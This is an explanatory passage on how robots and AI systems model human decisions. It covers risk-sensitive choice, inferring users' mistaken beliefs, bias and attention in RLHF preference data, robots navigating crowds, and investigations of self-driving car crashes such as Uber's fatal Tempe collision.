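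Kwon and colleagues tested this with a task in which a person and a robot arm stack cups into a tower. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. Most of the 50 people in an online survey chose the stable tower. The table shows each tower's value for some illustrative settings.

| a | c | Weight given to a 20% chance | Value of unstable tower | Value of stable tower |
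|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 21 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 15 | 20 |

The last two rows both predict that the person will choose the stable tower, but for different reasons. In the second row, the person overestimates the chance of success but doesn't care much about the extra points. In the third, they value every point equally but underestimate the chance of success. As with the person who kept turning down a coin flip, we can't tell from the choice alone which explanation is right.

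A second survey asked 30 people to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would cost $500, while stopping meant a fine for being late. When the light had a 95% chance of turning red, most people stopped, which was the better choice, and both models fitted equally well. When the chance was only 5%, most people still stopped, although accelerating was better on average. Only the risk-sensitive model could fit this behavior. Participants took the better option 93% of the time when the two options differed greatly in value, which suggests that carelessness alone doesn't explain their choices.

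The accuracy scores from these surveys are weak evidence because Kwon and colleagues tested the models on the same pooled answers used to fit them, and a model with several extra parameters is almost certain to match a single percentage.

The experiment with a real arm is more convincing. Ten people practised on ten towers and then built one with each version of the robot. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. The Boltzmann robot predicted the unstable one and often reached for the cup the person wanted. With the risk-sensitive robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance (p < 0.05 for both). Kwon and colleagues treat the shorter distance as a sign of safety, because the arm had to replan whenever it got in someone's way, but they didn't measure near misses.

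In the more dangerous example that motivated the work, a self-driving car is about to turn left across the path of a driver who may speed up to beat the light. The surveyed drivers erred towards caution instead, and a car that failed to predict this would mostly lose time. The risk-sensitive model also fit reckless drivers, but those drivers were simulated. Using the model requires knowing the rewards and probabilities the person faces.

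### Mistaken beliefs about how a machine moves

A person can plan well and still fail because the machine doesn't move as they expect. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) had a computer infer those expectations and use them to help the person.

1. The user attempts several tasks whose goals the computer knows.
2. The computer looks for rules of motion that would make those attempts nearly optimal. For any candidate rules, it calculates the value of each action as the user would see it, and the Boltzmann formula then gives the probability of what the user did. It keeps the rules that make the recorded actions most probable.
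3. When the user next presses a control, the computer works out where they expected to go. It then takes whichever real action comes closest to that result.

For example, some of the simulated users had their buttons mixed up. If a user believes that the left button moves them down, the computer moves them down when they press it. It doesn't need to know where the user is heading.

Watching a single task isn't enough to learn what a user believes the buttons do, because the user's actions would also fit the belief that every button leads straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different targets. In some tests they also added a prior that users expect only results that some real action could produce. The prior helped when the user had mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere, but not reliably when the mix-up varied from place to place.

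Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, 45 games with help and 45 without. They seemed to underestimate gravity, as players apparently also did in Hong and colleagues' later study. The inferred rules described a slower game than the real one. With help, the players landed successfully more often and crashed less (p < 0.0001 for both). They also made 84 control actions a minute with help, compared with 18 without. When asked on a seven-point scale whether their intended actions were carried out, they gave an average of 5.25 with help and 2.75 without.

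The experiment shows that the help worked, but it may not have worked by correcting a false belief. A player who understands gravity perfectly but reacts slowly would also perform better in a slower game. The help reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, and the experiment did not compare it with help that only slowed the lander down. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real physics but find it too hard to plan with.

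A robot can also use the inferred beliefs to learn what someone wants, though Reddy and colleagues tested this only in simulation. A robot that first learned the user's beliefs from tasks with known rewards, and then inferred a new reward, did much better than one that tried to learn both together. This agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't separate beliefs from rewards.

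### Facts that a person has missed

People can also be wrong about where things are. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026), a robot keeps two maps of a house, one with its estimate of where objects are and one with its estimate of where a person believes they are. Whenever the robot sees the person, it estimates their gaze from the direction their body faces and also estimates the route they have taken since it last saw them. It then updates the second map with every object the person should have seen on the way.

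In the test scenario, someone comes home after their children have thrown a party and moved most of the objects in the house. The person walks through the rooms with the robot following, then starts an activity such as cooking. The robot compares its two maps to find objects whose new location the person has missed, and a language model picks out those relevant to the activity.

On average, the robot's estimate of where the person believed an object to be was off by about 0.36 metres. When the language model considered one object at a time, it found only 41% of the relevant objects, but 77% of its selections were relevant. When it was given the whole list at once, it found 86% of the relevant objects, but only 56% of its selections were relevant. Kolb and colleagues prefer considering one object at a time because they expect people to mind wrong suggestions more than missing ones.

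These tests used a simulated person who noticed everything in view. Real people overlook things in plain sight, as in Banerjee and colleagues' model of drivers with limited attention, so the robot would often assume that someone knows about something they have missed. Kolb and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot, but the accuracy figures come from the simulation.

A robot that knows a person has a false belief still has to decide whether to mention it. The simulated robot in *MindHelper* (2026) stays silent until the belief causes a problem. For example, if David is wrong about where the apple is, the robot does nothing until he fails to find it, then fetches it from the refrigerator. This avoids needless interruptions, but waiting would be a poor choice if the person hadn't noticed that a pan was hot.

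### Comparisons that train language models

The same assumptions about human choice are built into the training of chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to a prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to score answers from these choices, and the language model then trains to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula for the choice, called the Bradley–Terry model, is the Boltzmann formula with two options:

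P(A chosen over B) = exp(β × r_A) / (exp(β × r_A) + exp(β × r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r_A − r_B)))

Here r is the score of an answer. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β × r_A) gives the second form. With a single β, usually 1, the model treats every judgment as equally reliable. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods that give each judge their own β, but notes that these still treat a judge as equally reliable in all contexts.

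*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates reliability as a function, together with the reward, and allows negative values for judges who tend to prefer the worse answer. This is more flexible, but it brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of reversed explanations, because changing the sign of every score and every β fits the judges' choices equally well. The method therefore needs a further assumption about which judges to trust.

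*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* sets β for each individual choice. A language model estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (t − D)))

where t is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. Suppose three biased votes favour one answer and one sound vote favours the other. With the same β for all four, the biased answer gets the higher score however small β is. The sound answer wins only if its vote has more than three times the β of each biased vote, because a vote's pull on two tied scores is proportional to its β.

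The table shows how often a language model gave the unbiased answer after training on such votes. Before this training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

| Biased votes for each sound vote | Fixed β | β set for each choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

No human judges took part. The researchers constructed the votes from test questions with a known unbiased answer, so they tested the method on cases with a clear error to find. The method also depends on the language model that detects bias. The share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points where that model was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four biases where it was close to guessing. The paper acknowledges a risk of paternalism, since the model might mistake a judge's unusual but genuine preference for bias.

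### Differences that are hard to see

A judge without any bias may still miss a difference that takes effort to notice, such as a subtle factual error in a fluent answer. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by letting β depend on how much attention a comparison gets. The log-odds of choosing one answer are then

η + β × (true difference in value)

where η covers habits such as favouring the first answer. When judges split almost evenly, either the answers are about equally good or the difference is large and β is small. The votes reveal only the product of the two, so collecting more of them doesn't help. Even if β is known, halving it roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to tell which of two answers is better.

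Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking from votes that are mostly right. In one of Xing's examples, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. The table sets η to 0 and uses one of the strengths for which Xing checked the result.

| Comparison | True difference | β | Share who choose the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

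The majority picks the better option in all three comparisons, but a standard reward model trained equally on them ranks B above A. The model scores B far above C because B beats C easily, and scores A only slightly above C because A beats C narrowly.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two language models. If one score per model explained all the votes, the log-odds of model 1 beating model 2 plus those of model 2 beating model 3 would equal those of model 1 beating model 3. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, 4.2% of the variation broke this rule, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). The departure is real but small. Uneven attention could cause it, but so could different people asking different questions. The result was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

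A second data set recorded 25 people making 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The most sensitive person's choices responded six times as strongly to a given difference as the least sensitive person's. Single choices revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, but response times tracked it, falling from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Xing recommends that platforms record how long judges take. The task had a visible right answer, so it is still unknown whether response times would reveal an error that a judge never noticed.

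### Assigned goals and short sessions

When these experiments score people's choices, they use a goal that the researchers assigned, such as tile values, tower points or a landing site. This makes errors measurable, but it assumes that participants adopt the goal completely. Someone who builds the stable tower may dislike watching cups fall, and the researchers would count that preference as a bias. Ghosal and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, since measuring β requires getting a person to adopt a known reward.

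The experiments with robots and games had between seven and twelve participants. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) draws on a larger sample of 120 people, who corrected a robot arm 3,585 times as it placed blocks. But the arm followed a preset path and didn't learn from the corrections, so the data can't show how people change their corrections once a robot responds to them.

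The length of a study may matter as much as its size. Ghosal and colleagues planned sessions of about 45 minutes, and Kwon and colleagues measured one tower per person with each robot. Over weeks of use, people get tired, bored and more skilled. Reddy and colleagues assumed that a user's beliefs about the machine stay the same, which is reasonable for an afternoon. After a month, however, the user may have learned how the machine really moves, and a robot that still corrected for the old mistake would change commands that were already right.

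## Robots among the public: field trials and crash investigations

The people a robot meets in a cafeteria or on a road have their own goals, and few have thought about how to behave around a robot. Its designers still have to assume something about what these people will do when the robot gets in their way.

### Crossing a crowded room

In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd becomes complicated enough, the robot's planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Trautman (2013) notes in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a usable path usually exists when this happens.

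A robot that expects no cooperation from pedestrians could freeze in a crowd even if it knew everyone's exact path, according to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018). Some engineers tried to prevent freezing by predicting individuals more precisely, because a robot that predicts each pedestrian separately has to allow for more possible positions the further ahead it looks, and the possible positions of several people soon cover the whole floor. Trautman and Krause concluded that neither individual prediction nor uncertainty has much to do with the problem.

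Suppose a row of people walks towards a robot that is 50 cm wide, with 40 cm gaps between them. If the robot treats their paths as fixed, it will find no way through. Real people would turn a shoulder or step aside, but only because the robot was coming. The black-box car in the merging simulation also treated the other driver's path as fixed, so it waited.

The remedy is to predict the robot and the people together. The model starts with the paths each of them would take alone, then multiplies the probability of every combination of paths by a factor for each pair of walkers at each moment:

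factor = 1 − α × exp(−d / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model rules out close encounters. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path, and repeats the calculation.

In a simplified example, a person would walk straight on 90% of the time and drift a metre to the side 10% of the time if no robot were there. The robot is considering going straight at them. With α at 0.99 and h at 0.5 metres, the factor is 0.01 if they meet head-on and 0.87 if they are a metre apart. The model then gives a 91% probability that the person moves aside, leaving the robot's path open.

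### The cafeteria trials

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) tested this assumption in a university cafeteria. Over about three months, a wheeled robot made 488 recorded runs of six metres through lunchtime crowds. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, and the robot received the positions of the five people it was most likely to hit.

An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The researchers counted these runs as unsafe, so the figures below are not collision rates.

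| Planner | Considers several destinations for each person | Expects people to make room | Unsafe runs | Unsafe share, adjusted for crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | Yes | No | 63% of 126 | 63% |
| Cooperative, basic | No | Yes | 28% of 89 | 42% |
| Cooperative, with destinations | Yes | Yes | 19% of 108 | 32% |

The last column adjusts for crowd density, because the cooperative planners had more of their runs in sparse crowds, where every planner did well. Weighting the published counts so that all three planners face the same mix of densities reduces the best planner's advantage from threefold to twofold. The adjusted figures are rough because some of the counts for dense crowds are tiny.

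The most informative comparison is between the first two rows. The basic cooperative planner did better than the noncooperative planner, even though it had a cruder model of where individuals were going. Trautman and colleagues explain that the noncooperative robot planned as if people could not see it. It found no safe way through the crowd, so it crept along the walls, where it couldn't steer precisely enough to be safe.

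A fourth planner drove straight ahead and slowed down or stopped to avoid collisions. It was always safe, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward until the crowd thinned out. People also found it hard to help the robot when it stood still, because they couldn't tell whether it had broken down or was waiting for them. At most densities, the best cooperative planner was nearly as fast as a human operator with a remote control.

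### When people don't make room

The 91% in the example comes from a formula that the designers chose without using recordings of people meeting robots. The formula also treats the robot as a member of the crowd, so people give way to it as they would to each other. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that people presumably don't behave exactly as the model predicts.

The researchers' first robot got little cooperation because diners hardly noticed it. It was a low base with a laptop on top and a camera about 90 cm off the ground, and it was nearly invisible in crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre. The researchers gave it a torso of camera arms, a tablet for a face and a sun hat, and people responded well. One diner noticed the robot turning on the spot to look for a clear path and kept stepping in front of it for fun. Above 0.8 people per square metre, diners stood almost shoulder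 to shoulder and couldn't make room even if they were willing, and all the autonomous planners consistently failed.

An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot throughout, which probably affected how people treated it. A robot that relied on cooperation without an operator nearby would need some way to detect when people weren't cooperating, just as the drone detected when a pedestrian's steps didn't match its forecast.

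A robot can also avoid the places where it would need such favours. Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) developed *Frozone*, which predicts where pedestrians are heading, marks the zone where the robot could freeze or obstruct them, and steers the robot around it. They report that the robot froze over 80% less often than with earlier methods in challenging scenarios.

### A bus that didn't yield and a car that did

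On a road, expecting others to make room can cause a crash. On 14 February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars was preparing to turn right on a wide boulevard in Mountain View, California. It had moved to the kerb to let other traffic pass on its left, but sandbags blocked its way. Waymo's own account, *Scenes from the streets* (2016), describes what followed. The car let some vehicles pass, then angled back towards the centre of the lane at about 2 mph and touched the side of a bus travelling at 15 mph. The car had detected the bus but predicted that the bus would yield, because the car was ahead. Nobody was hurt, according to DW's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus* (2016).

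The test driver had watched the bus in the mirror and also expected it to slow down or stop. A model that matched the driver's judgment would have made the same mistake. Google's engineers replayed the incident and thousands of variations in simulation, then changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. In Bayesian terms, they gave the car a different prior for each type of vehicle.

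Nine years later, a Zoox robotaxi crashed after making the opposite prediction. Zoox described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), which it filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. If another car crept out of a driveway and then stopped, a Zoox vehicle travelling faster than 40 mph could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into its lane. The Zoox vehicle would then plan its path around that prediction and have no time to respond when the car stayed put.

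The crash happened in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 and involved a Zoox robotaxi without passengers. According to Zoox's statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*, the robotaxi slowed down and steered right because it expected the other car to keep moving. The other car instead stopped to let the robotaxi pass, and the robotaxi braked hard but could not avoid hitting it. Nobody was injured. Zoox paused its driverless service, found the cause within three days and had updated the software on all its vehicles by 17 April. The recall covered 270 of them.

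Software that assumed other drivers were less likely to yield would have helped in the bus collision but not in the Las Vegas robotaxi's, where the software already predicted that the other driver would not yield. Both vehicles acted on a single prediction about a driver who might or might not have yielded. Planners that prepare for several possible futures are designed for such situations and did better than single-future planners in recorded traffic, but neither company's account gives enough detail to tell whether one would have prevented these collisions.

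### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and one operator was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates the causes of accidents but doesn't assign legal blame, had access to the system's logs. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is therefore an unusually detailed record of the failure of a vehicle's model of people.

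The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, bicyclist, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the typical goal of that class and the object's earlier positions.

- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane generally got the goal of travelling along that lane.
- An object classed as "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal. The software could still predict that they would cross, but only from their movement while it continuously classed them as a pedestrian.

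Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions and started again. The table shows how it classified the woman as she walked across the road.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
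| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, on a collision course |

The software never classed her as a pedestrian. For the classes it did assign, its list of possible goals did not include crossing the road, just as the list used by the robot at the table did not include the sugar bowl. Her steady movement across the lanes was evidence against every path the software predicted, but each time it changed her class, it discarded that evidence and went back to its prior. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, into the space she was walking towards.

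More driving would not have added the missing goal to the software. Uber's fleet had already driven this route about 50,000 times, yet the software's design made no allowance for jaywalkers. The fleet's operators told NTSB investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and the company trained them for it on a closed course with motorised dummies.

### A second assumption, about the operator

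The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake immediately. Uber had been concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so in any emergency that called for very hard braking, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, as in this case, it sounded an alert and began to slow the vehicle gradually. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

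This design includes its own human model, which assumes that the operator is watching the road and will react in time. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down toward the phone for 34% of the time the SUV was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start an action that prevented the crash.

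The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It treated her distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency of people to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. People are consistently poor at this kind of monitoring, and they get worse at it as the machine becomes more reliable. Uber had removed the second operator from its vehicles about five months before the crash and rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras facing the remaining one. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to a poor safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment.

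The false prediction explains why the software recognised the danger so late, but several other safeguards could have prevented the crash. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

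After the crash, Uber made crossing outside a crosswalk a possible goal for pedestrians, kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and removed the one-second delay. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. The simulation doesn't show how much the new goal contributed, because the new software also classified her correctly, which the old software never did. Measuring that would require a separate run with each change.

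### Investigations that don't reveal what the car expected

Most investigations do not identify a prediction about a person as clearly as those into the Tempe and Las Vegas crashes did. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the regulator opened an investigation into how the vehicles are meant to behave around schools during drop-off and pick-up. Waymo replied that its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at 14 mph.

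That comparison starts from the moment the child appeared. A driver who expects children to run out near a school may already be going more slowly by then, so what the car's software predicted before that moment could matter. As summarised in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), NTSB's preliminary findings cover the child's movements and the car's braking, but not what the software had predicted.

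The same article reports that another Waymo vehicle, in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no. The car deferred to that answer, as the off-switch game recommends when a person is reliable, and drove past the bus while its stop arms were out. Nobody was hurt. Both investigations were still open in March 2026.

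NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) uses similar wording for a different fault. It concerns software from the company Avride that could carry out "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". The phrase refers to the car's own steering and doesn't establish that the software had misjudged another road user.

### From single crashes to rates

Investigators can trace one failure from a design choice to an injury, second by second if the logs are good enough, but measuring how common such failures are requires counting crashes and miles. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. The company's driverless cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time, which works out to less than one such crash per million miles.

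In 48 of the 78 crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When the Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always being too cautious or stopping in the wrong place. This pattern is quite different from what one would expect from the Tempe and Las Vegas cases alone. But the count covers only one company, and we can't tell from it how many of the mistakes came from a wrong prediction about a person, since a car can stop in the wrong place for other reasons. In one case, the cause was a routing error that had sent the car onto a motorway it wasn't approved for.

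It is also hard to tell from crash records whether a different human model would have done better. The cafeteria trials could address this question because they tested several planners in the same room, though the crowds were not equally dense. After a crash, the company usually reruns the event with new software, which shows whether the change prevents that crash but not how it affects the rest of the car's driving. Google's change, for example, should make its cars wait for more buses, including some that would have let them in, and crash reports don't record those waits.
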